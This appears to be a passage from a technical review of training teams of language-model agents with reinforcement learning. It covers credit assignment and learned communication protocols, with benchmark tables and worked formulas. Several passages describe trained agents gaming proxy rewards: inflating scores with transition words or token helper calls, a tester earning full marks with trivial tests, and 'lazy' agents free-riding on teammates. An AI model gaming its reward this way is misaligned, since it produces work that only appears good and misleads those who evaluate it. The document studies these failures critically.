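Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on two writing tasks, using a pair of Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion weights each. In the first task, both models summarise the same Reddit post, one briefly and the other in detail. In the second, they expand a scientific paper's abstract into an introduction, with one writing the background and the other the methods and experiments. The trained models write at the same time and do not see each other's text. The table gives the combined score, as a percentage of the maximum.

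| Method | Summaries | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, 4 billion weights | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Untrained pair, writing in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Untrained pair, second model reads the first | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 |

These scores capture only part of what "quality" usually means. The structure score depends on how long the second text is compared with the first and how many different words it uses. A detailed summary gets full marks for length if it is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the brief one. The consistency score measures how many words the two texts share, and for summaries an overlap of 3% is enough for full marks.

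The coherence score counts kinds of transition words, such as those that introduce an example or a contrast. For summaries it is

coherence = min(0.6 × log(n + 1), 1)

where n is the number of kinds present, out of twelve. With a natural logarithm, one kind earns 0.42 and five earn the full score, whether or not the argument makes sense. The prompt for the detailed summary also tells the model to use transition words.

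Most of the improvement in summaries came from the structure score, which rose from 25.9% for the untrained parallel pair to 98.7% for the trained pair. The models learned to coordinate their lengths without seeing each other's text, but each could do so by settling on a usual length. In the introductions, the trained pair's coherence score was 69.7%, slightly below the single model's 71.1%. The evaluation used the same measures that MAGRPO was trained to maximise, and none of the other methods had been trained on them. The results therefore show that MAGRPO can raise a team's score, but they are weak evidence that people would prefer the texts.

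The trained pair finished a summary in 2.1 seconds, compared with 6.6 for the single model. The untrained parallel pair was just as fast, so the speedup came from running two smaller models side by side.

### Coding experiments

For coding, Liu and colleagues compared the helper and main coder with a single model of seven billion weights. They tested them on HumanEval and on CoopHumanEval, a set they built from problems that two programmers can usefully divide. The tests columns show the average share of unit tests passed. The other two columns are for HumanEval.

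| Method | Tests, HumanEval | Tests, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 | – | – |
| One 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 | – | – |
| Two 3B models, untrained, in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 | 22.7 | 53.9 |
| Two 3B models, untrained, main coder reads helper's code | 56.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 | 63.1 |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
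| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 86.7 |

The best evidence for joint training is the comparison between the untrained parallel pair and the pair trained for one turn. Both pairs use the same kind of model and the same prompts, and the agents don't talk to each other in either pair. Training raised the test pass rate by 19 percentage points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval. The trained pair even did better than an untrained pair whose main coder could read the helper's function.

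The models may have learned which function a helper is likely to write for a given kind of problem. But the main coder may also have learned to rely less on the helper. Liu and colleagues found that the main coder often wrote a complete backup solution or made only small final additions to the helper's result. The test scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The team has a small advantage over a single model on HumanEval. It passed 68.4% of tests after several turns, compared with 64.8% for the untrained 7B model, but with one turn it did worse than the single model. Liu and colleagues report no significant improvement over the single model in tests passed.

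In the version with several turns, the team also received outside feedback. The main text describes this as error reports from a syntax checker and from running the code, while an appendix describes suggested edits from Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model whose prompt included the unit tests. The single model had only one turn, so it could not use such feedback. When the agents revised their work without outside feedback, the second turn scored about the same as the first, so the feedback probably explains most of the gain from the extra turn.

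On CoopHumanEval, the team's lead is larger and does not depend on feedback. With one turn, the team passed 71.2% of tests, compared with 66.7% for the trained 7B model, and with several turns it passed 75.0%. However, Liu and colleagues chose these problems because they can be divided. The test set also seems very small. Most of the reported rates for solving a problem completely are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 problems, so a single problem would change the rate by about six percentage points.

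The combined score exaggerates the improvement because it includes bonuses for calling the helper's function and for adding further logic. Agents can earn both without dividing the work sensibly. In one solution, the helper's function can swap upper and lower case in a whole string, but the main function calls it once per character. The single models have no helper to call, so the team can be compared with them only on the tests.

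### MAPoRL trains agents to discuss

In February 2025, before MAGRPO appeared, *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAPoRL, a method for training agents that do read each other's answers. Several models first answer a question independently, then see all the answers and revise their own over further turns. A majority vote decides the final answer. A separate verifier network estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

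An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its current answer with the average scores of all agents in later turns:

reward(a, t) = [ V(a, t) + Σ_{t′>t} γ^(t′−t) × V̄(t′) ] / Σ_{t′≥t} γ^(t′−t)

V(a, t) is the score of agent a's answer in turn t, V̄(t′) is the average score of all agents in a later turn t′, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later turns. In Park and colleagues' illustration, three agents score 0.99, 0.51 and 0.18 in the first turn, and the averages in the next two turns are 0.58 and 0.94. With γ = 1, an agent's reward for its first answer is the mean of its own score and the two later averages, which is 0.84 for the first agent and 0.57 for the third. MAGRPO would give both agents the same reward. MAPoRL rewards every agent for better later answers by the team, but also rewards each for its own current answer. It trains the agents using PPO with a critic,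 clipping and a KL penalty.

Park and colleagues trained Phi-3 models with 3.4 billion weights and tested them in groups of three on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without training, accuracy was about 68% in the first turn, 69% in the second and 64% in the third, so discussion eventually lowered accuracy. Training applied only from the second turn onward, where the trained agents reached about 80% and then 81%. The trained models scored about the same as the original model when given the question alone, so they had learned to make better use of other answers rather than simply becoming better at mathematics.

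Some of this ability carried over to another subject. Agents trained on ANLI, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, reached 72% on GSM8K after three turns, compared with 64% for untrained agents. When Park and colleagues instead trained models to imitate 1,280 of the best discussions between untrained agents, third-turn accuracy on GSM8K fell to 52.5%.

Zhao and colleagues later got 84.4% on GSM8K from the same base model, without any training, by pairing an agent that reasons in words with one that can run code. MAPoRL does improve on untrained discussion, but dividing the work differently and adding a tool for calculation achieved slightly more than its training did. Training the pair as well raised accuracy to 88.7%.

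## Should each agent get its own share of the credit?

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, turn or token contributed to a joint result. When the whole team shares one advantage, training can penalise a helper's correct code because the main coder made a mistake, or reward an idle cook for soup its partner made. Dividing the credit takes extra computation and can introduce errors, so it has to work better than simply averaging over more attempts.

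### How much a team score reveals about one agent

Suppose each of N agents adds an amount cᵢ to the team's reward, so that R = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N. Suppose also that the amounts are independent and all have variance σ². The total then has variance Nσ². Its covariance with one agent's amount is only σ², because the other agents' amounts are unrelated to it. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

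corr(R, cᵢ) = σ² / (σ√N × σ) = 1/√N

The correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's reward is 0.5 with four agents and 0.25 with sixteen. Its square, 1/N for a team of N agents, is the share of the variation in the reward that comes from that agent. The rest comes from the other agents and adds noise to that agent's update. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise, but it takes about N times as many attempts to match the precision of scoring the agent separately.

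The correlation can be even lower when the team succeeds only if every agent does. If four agents each succeed half the time, independently, the correlation is about 0.26. With sixteen agents it is 0.004, and almost every group of attempts contains only team failures.

The shared reward is still right on average if all the agents update together on the same attempts. The main drawback of not dividing the credit is that training needs more attempts, and much of the disagreement is about whether running that many is practical for language models.

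### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward also allows free riders, members that benefit from the others' work without adding to it. This can happen without any selfish motive, because if a team succeeds while one agent does nothing, the training update makes doing nothing more likely.

In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) call such members lazy agents. They suggest that laziness can arise when an agent cannot tell whether it caused the reward. To correct this, they look for causal links between each agent's observations and the team reward, and penalise agents that lack them.

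Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same behaviour in a pair of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems. The agents were trained with ReMA, an earlier method in which one agent plans and monitors while a reasoning agent does the calculations. The two take turns and share one set of weights but have different prompts. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner came to dominate. The reasoning agent often left its message blank, or copied or summarised what the planner had written.

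The ReMA team, with seven billion weights, averaged 52.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%. Prompting the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 from 74.4% to 75.6%, a gain of six problems.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to ReMA's training objective, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If two attempts both earn an advantage of +1, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/6 in a six-turn attempt. Short successes therefore get more reinforcement per turn, and lazy attempts tended to be short early in training. The formula also implies a larger penalty per turn for short failures, although the researchers say the penalty is milder. So the argument explains a preference for short successes, but not for short attempts in general.

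In the experiments, putting the division back into the researchers' improved method lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench from 52.3% to 47.9%. Removing it did not completely eliminate the laziness, so they also tried to measure each step's contribution.

### Counterfactuals, value mixing and plain PPO

Researchers had worked on this problem for years with small networks. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared what an agent did with what it might have done instead. Their method, COMA, trains a central critic Q(s, a), which predicts the team's return from the state s and the joint action a. Agent i's advantage is

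Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) × Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

where b runs over the agent's possible actions, hᵢ is its history and a₋ᵢ is what its teammates did. The sum is the average predicted return if the teammates keep their actions and agent i draws a new one from its policy. This baseline does not depend on the action the agent actually took, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

In one of the coding pair's attempts, the helper wrote a correct prime test, but the main function returned x and y in the wrong order. Almost any other helper function would have failed too, so an accurate critic would give all the helper's options a value near zero, and the helper's advantage would be about zero instead of −0.25. The main coder would still get a negative advantage, because a correct main function would have passed. But the method depends on listing the alternatives. A unit in the video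 game StarCraft has a short list of moves and attacks, while a language model has far too many possible replies to list.

QMIX, by Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), takes another route. Each agent learns a value Qᵢ for its own actions, and a mixing network combines these into a value for the team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Q_N; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

In QMIX, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's, so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action and together these choices maximize the team's value. But QMIX cannot exactly represent the values in a game where one agent's best action depends on what the other does at the same moment. For example, the team might earn 10 if both agents choose X, 7 if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently.

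*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) weakened the case for such methods. It trained agents with PPO on the undivided team reward. The main version, MAPPO, adds a central critic but uses neither counterfactuals nor value mixing. It matched or beat leading methods, including QMIX, on most tasks in four groups of games, among them StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi. Large batches were among the settings that improved results, and simulated games can supply them easily. Language-model training often compares only four or eight attempts at a problem, so this success may not carry over.

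### Fixing the comparison before dividing the reward

Some failures that look like misplaced credit come from a poor baseline. Feng and colleagues' method, Dr. MAS, keeps one team reward but compares it with different statistics for each agent:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

The average μₖ and standard deviation σₖ cover only the turns in which agent k acted. If an agent acts three times in one attempt, that attempt's reward counts three times.

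Suppose four attempts at a question score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the search agent acts once in each of the last two. Ordinary GRPO uses the average (0.75) and standard deviation (0.43) of all four scores, so the search agent gets advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The net effect of the update is to discourage its replies, whatever they contained. If the average and standard deviation come only from the two attempts in which the search agent acted, both are 0.5, and its advantages are +1 and −1, which sum to zero.

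The mismatch also makes updates erratic. Feng and colleagues show that overall statistics multiply the expected squared size of agent k's gradient by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the overall average and standard deviation. In the example this factor is 5/3, and using the agent's own statistics reduces it to 1. In training, ordinary GRPO produced large spikes in the gradients, most of all for the search agent.

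The correction mattered most when agents had separate weights. On the question-answering task, it raised accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8% for the team of three seven-billion-parameter models that had stopped calling its search agent. With shared weights, the same change raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.5%. Much of the larger gain was a recovery of accuracy lost under ordinary GRPO, since a single trained agent scored 42.1%. Most of the recovery came from changing the scale of the advantages, as using each agent's own standard deviation with the overall average gave 42.9%.

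Dr. MAS does not estimate how much of the reward each agent deserves. If every agent acts exactly once in every attempt, Dr. MAS computes the same advantages as GRPO. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit across agents and turns remains an unsolved problem and a source of instability.

Zhao and colleagues' AT-GRPO changes which replies the program compares. To avoid comparing repairs of good drafts with repairs of bad ones, it samples four replies from the same agent to exactly the same text. It scores all four, uses their average as the baseline, and continues the attempt from the best one. Each agent's reward also includes a score for its own job:

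rᵢ = α × r_team + r_local,i

In the coding team, for example, the coder's local score is the share of tests its program passes, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. A tester could earn full marks with trivially easy tests, which shows how hard it is to design local rewards.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3 models with eight billion weights. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Plan-Path is route-finding on a grid, and CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems.

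| Method | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path | CodeContests | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 54.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 12.1 | 54.8 |
| Untrained team | 72.0 | 16.0 | 71.0 | 17.6 | 56.5 |
| Team, GRPO | 99.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 10.3 | 53.2 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 18.1 | 56.8 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 18.1 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the results on long planning tasks as a rise from 14.0–47.0% for a single trained agent to 96.0–99.5% for the team. The single-agent range leaves out Sudoku, where that agent reached 54%. More importantly, the comparison is weak evidence about credit, because the team included an agent that could run code, such as a search algorithm for the shortest path, whereas the single agent chose moves directly. Even ordinary GRPO brought the team to 99% on Sudoku and 96% on Plan-Path.

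The benefit of the new comparison is clearest on Sokoban, where the team's success rate rose from 30% to at least 96%. A bad push in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable, so attempts probably diverge quickly and make a shared average misleading. On CodeContests, training with ordinary GRPO made the team worse, while training with AT-GRPO did not. Even with AT-GRPO, a team of small models with 1.7 billion weights each solved at most 11.5% of the Sokoban puzzles.

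Larger teams also seemed to benefit from AT-GRPO. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 18.2% to 47.7% as the researchers added agents, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 34.1% with seven agents. However, the two-agent team in the main experiments reached 50% to 57% on the same problems, so the larger teams were not the most accurate. It is unclear how much the local scores contributed, because the researchers set α to 1 without tuning it and their main comparison has no version of AT-GRPO without local scores.

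### Learned critics credit turns, not agents

The group behind MAGRPO later brought back the critic. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, trained a network V to predict the team's future reward from all the agents' histories together. The advantage of turn t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(h(t+1)) − V(h(t))

where r is the team's reward, h is the joint history and γ discounts later rewards. If the predicted reward rises after a turn, that turn gets credit at once, even if the actual reward arrives several turns later.

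A critic also saves attempts. The version of MAGRPO in this comparison samples K joint replies to every history it reaches, so the number of attempts branches at each turn. For n agents and H turns, one episode takes

nK(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

model calls. Two agents over four turns need 680 calls with K = 4 and 60 with K = 2. The critic method needs only one reply per agent and turn, or eight calls.

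Liu and colleagues tested three methods on a two-turn coding task and two four-turn Minecraft building tasks. In the Minecraft tasks, two agents with different materials had to build block letters or a house. The building score is the number of correctly placed blocks divided by the number of blocks in the plan, the building or both.

| Method | Coding, tests passed | Letters | House |
|---|---|---|---|
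| MAGRPO | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| One critic per agent | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| One central critic | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

On coding, the central critic did about as well as MAGRPO but settled after about 2,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO. Its clearest lead was on the letters, where MAGRPO had to estimate its baseline from just two attempts because four would have required too many computing resources. On short writing tasks with detailed scores, all three methods performed similarly.

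The central critic gives every agent the same δ, so it divides credit between turns but not between agents. Separate critics performed worst, even though they produce different advantages for each agent. Those advantages are useful only if they reflect each agent's contribution, and each critic had to predict rewards from its own agent's history alone, although the rewards also depended on a partner whose behaviour kept changing.

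*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* tries to give the critic better information than long transcripts. A small recurrent network summarises what each agent can know, and both the agent and the critic use the summary. During training, this network also learns to predict the partner's next action and hidden facts about the task, using labels made from the completed attempt. These labels provide a learning signal at every turn, even when the reward comes only at the end. The method outperformed a plain actor-critic on Minecraft, web-search and tool-use tasks, but it too uses a single advantage for the whole team.

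### Shapley values and measured influence

Cooperative game theory has a standard rule for dividing a joint result. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the result, taken over every order in which the members could join:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all groups that exclude agent i, |S| is the group's size, and v(S) is the result it achieves. Suppose the main coder alone passes 60% of the tests, the helper alone passes none, and together they pass 100%. The helper adds nothing if it joins first and 40 points if it joins second, so its share is the average of the two, 20 points. The main coder adds 60 points if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, so its share is 80. The shares always add up to the team's gain over having no agents.

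Exact shares require a result for every possible group: 16 groups for four agents and 65,536 for sixteen. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the same kind of averaging without the groups. They collect steps with similar meanings from different attempts. For each step, they compare the probability of the next step with and without that step in the model's history. The average change is the step's influence, which they combine with the ordinary advantage.

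This quantity is quite different from a Shapley value because it compares predictions rather than team results. A confident but wrong instruction can strongly influence the next step, and only the outcome part of the advantage distinguishes that instruction from a useful one.

The full method, Dr. MAMR, also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. It rewards a restart if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With seven billion weights, the team averaged 58.4% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for the single trained model. With fourteen billion, it reached 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for the single model. On OlympiadBench, leaving out the influence measure reduced accuracy from 52.3% to 45.3%, while leaving out restarts reduced it to 50.6%. Rewarding influence seems to help even though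 influence is only a stand-in for contribution.

### Bids that decide who acts and who gets paid

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, let the agents themselves set the division. At each turn every agent submits a bid, and the highest bidder acts. The winning bid b(t), between 0 and 1, is also the fraction of the turn's value that goes back to whoever acted before:

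v(t) = r(t) + b(t+1) × v(t+1)

credit(t) = (1 − b(t)) × v(t)

Suppose a logger, a miner and a smith act in turn with winning bids of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and only the smith's turn earns a reward, of 10. Each agent's bid is the fraction of its proceeds that it passes back to the agent before it. The smith keeps 2 and passes 8 to the miner, who keeps 4 and passes 4 to the logger. The logger keeps 1.6, and the program discards the other 2.4 because no agent acted earlier. Bidding high therefore helps an agent win the turn but leaves it with a smaller share of the proceeds.

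The agents learn to bid through a counterfactual test. The program returns to a turn that more than one agent wanted, lets the runner-up act instead, and plays the episode to its end. If the team earns more that way, training makes the original winner more likely to bid lower. Like COMA, this method compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but it plays out the alternative instead of using a critic's estimate. This requires an environment that the program can restore to an earlier state.

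Three agents with four billion weights each learned to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. On new worlds, their average reward was 41.5 (standard error about 6), compared with 20.3 (standard error about 4) for a single model trained with the same compute. During training, the full method reached a reward of about 42. The reward fell to about 31 when the researchers kept the auction that chooses who acts but replaced the bids in the credit formula with random numbers, and to about 15 when the agents took turns instead. Choosing who acts probably accounts for more of the improvement than dividing the reward does, although the team that took turns also used a different credit rule.

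### Credit from what teammates say later

A verifier often identifies the exact mistake in an earlier solution, but an ordinary reward only lowers the probability of the whole solution. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier's message to find the tokens responsible for the mistake.

After each attempt, an external language model reads up to four replies that followed a given reply and extracts facts from them, such as corrections and warnings. The training program then computes the probability of every token in the original reply twice, once with the facts in the prompt and once without:

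δ(token) = log π(token | history, facts) − log π(token | history)

Suppose a solver wrote that 9 is prime because it is odd, and the verifier later objected that 9 is 3 × 3. With this objection in the prompt, the model gives the word "prime" a lower probability, so that word gets negative credit. The solver's harmless opening words keep about the same probability and get almost no credit. Training adds this token-level credit to the Dr. MAS advantage and gradually reduces the credit's weight. The trained agents work without the facts or the external model.

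Later messages can also be wrong, so the method filters them in two stages. It first ranks facts by whether successful attempts at the same problem followed them and failed attempts violated them. It then removes each remaining fact in turn to check whether that fact shifted the reply's token probabilities in the direction the outcome supports.

With this method, a solver and a verifier with four billion weights each averaged 64.3% on six sets of mathematics problems, 8.9 percentage points more than with Dr. MAS and outcome rewards alone. In a separate ablation, the fully filtered method beat outcome rewards by 15.3 points, but every incomplete version did worse than outcome rewards alone, by about 16 points when raw messages replaced the filtered facts. The agents' messages thus contain useful information about credit, but they can badly mislead training unless they are checked against results.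 The method also gets help from an external model, which its competitors lack, and it is unknown how much of the gain comes from that model.

### The case for leaving credit undivided

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, avoided the problem by training only one member of the team. According to its technical report on Kimi K2.5 (2026), an orchestrator learns when to create subagents and what to assign them, while the subagents' weights stay fixed. One reason given in the report is that credit is ambiguous, because whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents worked well. With the subagents frozen, training the orchestrator becomes an ordinary single-agent problem.

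Scale helps explain this choice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites figures of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. If 100 agents contributed equally and independently to the team reward, its correlation with any one agent's contribution would be 0.1.

The orchestrator still needs a signal for dividing work well. For each stage, Moonshot counts critical steps: the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counts 20 for them, so splitting a job unevenly saves little. The survey treats this count as a credit signal that distinguishes real parallel work from padding, but it measures speed rather than contribution, so a useless subagent that finishes before the slowest one adds nothing to the count. The drawback of the whole approach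 is that subagents never learn from the team's results, such as how to report findings in the form the orchestrator needs.

Others train every agent but give them all the same credit. In November 2026, the company General Reasoning reported success using a single shared advantage for Avalon-M1, a model it trained to play every member of a team. Mao and Perrault also used a single team score to train seven agents in Cleanup, and the agents learned to clean and to harvest. Such results show that agents can specialise without divided credit.

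These experiments do not settle the question, because they differ in batch size, weight sharing and task. Larger batches average out more of the noise from teammates. Separate weights let agents learn different behaviour from the same advantage, which was necessary in Cleanup, but they also made the search team in Feng and colleagues' experiments more fragile. The task matters because a team reward penalises idleness only when the idle agent's work was necessary, as the two Overcooked kitchens showed.

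The missing comparison would give each method the same starting models, number of attempts and total compute, and vary only how the reward is divided. It would repeat this for teams of different sizes. Most of the trained language-model teams used to test divided credit had two or three members, for which 1/√N is still 0.71 or 0.58. The theory predicts that dividing the credit would matter much more with sixteen agents, but these experiments did not test teams of that size.

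## How can agents learn a communication protocol from reward alone?

A communication protocol specifies who sends what to whom, when, and how the recipient interprets it. A message raises the team's reward only if it leads a teammate to act better, so the sender's credit depends on what another agent does next. Language models start with a language that people already share, whereas the first neural networks that learned to communicate started with symbols that had no meaning until training.

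### The smallest signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard example in 1969. A sender sees whether the world is in state 0 or state 1, which are equally likely, and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and picks action 0 or 1. Both players earn 1 if the action number matches the state number and 0 otherwise.

Each player has four pure strategies (fixed rules with no randomness). The table gives the average payoff for all 16 pairs.

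| Sender | 0 after A, 1 after B | 1 after A, 0 after B | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 0, B in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B in state 0, A in state 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two sender-receiver pairs communicate perfectly, two always fail, and the other twelve do no better than chance. The two perfect pairs give the signals opposite meanings, so a sender from one and a receiver from the other would always fail. Agents from teams that learned separately can misunderstand each other for the same reason.

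A short formula shows why learning is hard. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the sender sends B in states 0 and 1, and let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that the receiver picks action 1 after A and after B. Then

average payoff = 1/2 + 1/2 × (p₁ − p₀) × (q_B − q_A)

The difference p₁ − p₀ measures how much the signal depends on the state, and q_B − q_A measures how much the action depends on the signal. If either is zero, the payoff is 0.5 whatever the other is. Players who start at random have zero for both, so neither can improve the payoff unless the other also changes. Even when both differences reach 0.1, the payoff is only 0.505, which is hard to distinguish from chance when rewards are noisy.

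Simple learners can still develop a shared code from reward alone. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) models them as drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn per state, with balls for the two signals, and the receiver has one urn per signal, with balls for the two actions. After each success, both players add another ball of the kind they drew. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, a success in the first round raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.514. This small gain makes further successes more likely, because the two new balls fit the same code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) credits Argiento and colleagues (2009) with showing that such learners eventually reach a perfect code in this two-state game. Larger games also have equilibria in which several states share a signal and neither player can improve the code alone.

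### Sending gradients through the channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods for training neural networks on this problem. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is treated as another action. Each agent's network predicts the team's future reward for every possible action and message. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest predictions, but occasionally picks at random. Training then moves the predictions towards the rewards that followed. If the sender tries a useful message before the recipient can interpret it, no reward follows and the sender becomes less likely to try it again.

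Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) exploits the fact that a single program trains all the agents:

1. During training, the sender outputs a real number m instead of a symbol.
2. The program adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so the recipient gets m̂ = logistic(m + noise).
3. The recipient uses m̂ and its own observation to predict the reward of its actions.
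4. The program measures the recipient's prediction error and calculates how a small change in m̂ would have altered it. It passes this gradient back to the sender's weights.
5. After training, the sender sends 1 if m is positive and 0 if it is not.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the sender's weights θ is

∂error/∂θ = ∂error/∂m̂ × ∂m̂/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

RIAL gives a sender only the amount of reward that followed the message it chose, while DIAL also gives it the direction in which to change the message, so it doesn't have to try the alternatives.

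The noise in step 2 prepares the messages for the rounding in step 5. Without it, the sender could encode fine distinctions in the decimals, and rounding would destroy them. If the noise is typically about 2 in size, an output of 0.5 may arrive as anything from 0.18 to 0.92, whereas an output of 6 arrives as 0.98 or more. Training therefore favours extreme outputs, which keep their meaning after rounding.

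Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. The team earns 1 if a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, and loses 1 if the announcement is wrong. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL's solution used the switch to record whether one or two prisoners had already been there. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights did best, and RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate.

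The difference was larger in a game where each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name its partner's. They could exchange one bit per step, and four bits arrived in time for the answer. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's failure with a simpler game. Before the agents share a code, the reward after every message averages zero, so a RIAL sender has no reason to prefer one message to another. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the recipient saw and did, so its updates do not cancel out.

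### Averages, gates and addresses

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, dropped symbols altogether. In their model, CommNet, each agent receives the average of its teammates' hidden states, the internal numbers that summarise what each network has taken in. For J agents, agent j receives

c_j = (1/(J − 1)) × Σ_{k≠j} h_k

and computes its next hidden state from h_j and c_j. Gradients can flow through the average, so training adjusts what every agent contributes. Unlike DIAL, CommNet keeps its messages continuous after training.

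One test used 500 agents, each of which knew only its own number. Five of them were picked each round, and each had to pull a different one of five levers. CommNet's agents pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents that could not communicate. But pulling levers at random would cover 67%, so this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of communication.

A traffic simulation gives better evidence. Cars that see only their immediate surroundings choose between driving on and braking, and an episode fails if any two collide. With the best type of network, cars using CommNet failed in 1.6% of episodes and cars without messages in 9.4%. Cars that learned discrete symbols from reward alone failed in 8.4%, which is hardly distinguishable from the rate without messages, given the variation between runs. The symbols did not help at all on a harder map, but on an easy map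 they reduced failures from 15.8% to 1.1%.

An average gives irrelevant messages as much weight as vital ones. IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) introduced in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0) for each sender:

c_j = (1/(J − 1)) × C Σ_{k≠j} g_k h_k

Here g_k is agent k's gate and C is a learned matrix. No gradient passes through the gate's on-off choice, so IC3Net trains the gate from reward with a policy gradient. It also gives each agent an individual reward. In a hunting game, the prey learned to stay silent because its messages would have given away its position. Predators that gained from each other's success kept their gates open almost all the time.

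Singh and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, as they did in the traffic simulation. On the medium map, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of episodes and CommNet in 54.3%. Since every gate was open, the gain came from scoring each car separately, not from learning when to communicate. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises the gate as a black box because it learns only from reward and has no explicit measure of whether the agents' beliefs differ.

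TarMAC lets agents direct their messages. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, split each message into a signature s_k, which describes whom it might concern, and a content vector v_k. Each recipient j produces a query q_j, which describes what it needs, and the match between the two sets the weight of each message:

w_jk = exp(q_j · s_k / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_j · s_l / √d)

c_j = Σ_k w_jk v_k

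The dot product is large when the query and signature are similar, d is their length, and the weights for each recipient add up to one. In a search game, an agent looking for something blue began to weight a teammate's messages heavily when that teammate passed a blue shape, and the agent later reached that shape.

On a hard traffic map, TarMAC succeeded in 84.6% of episodes with one round of messages before each move and 97.1% with two. CommNet succeeded in 78.9%, and cars that didn't communicate succeeded in 74.1%. Adding the second round improved success more than switching from CommNet to one-round TarMAC did. Messages containing a single number worked almost as well as messages containing 64. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes later methods that learn a graph of who communicates with whom.

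### Codes without human words

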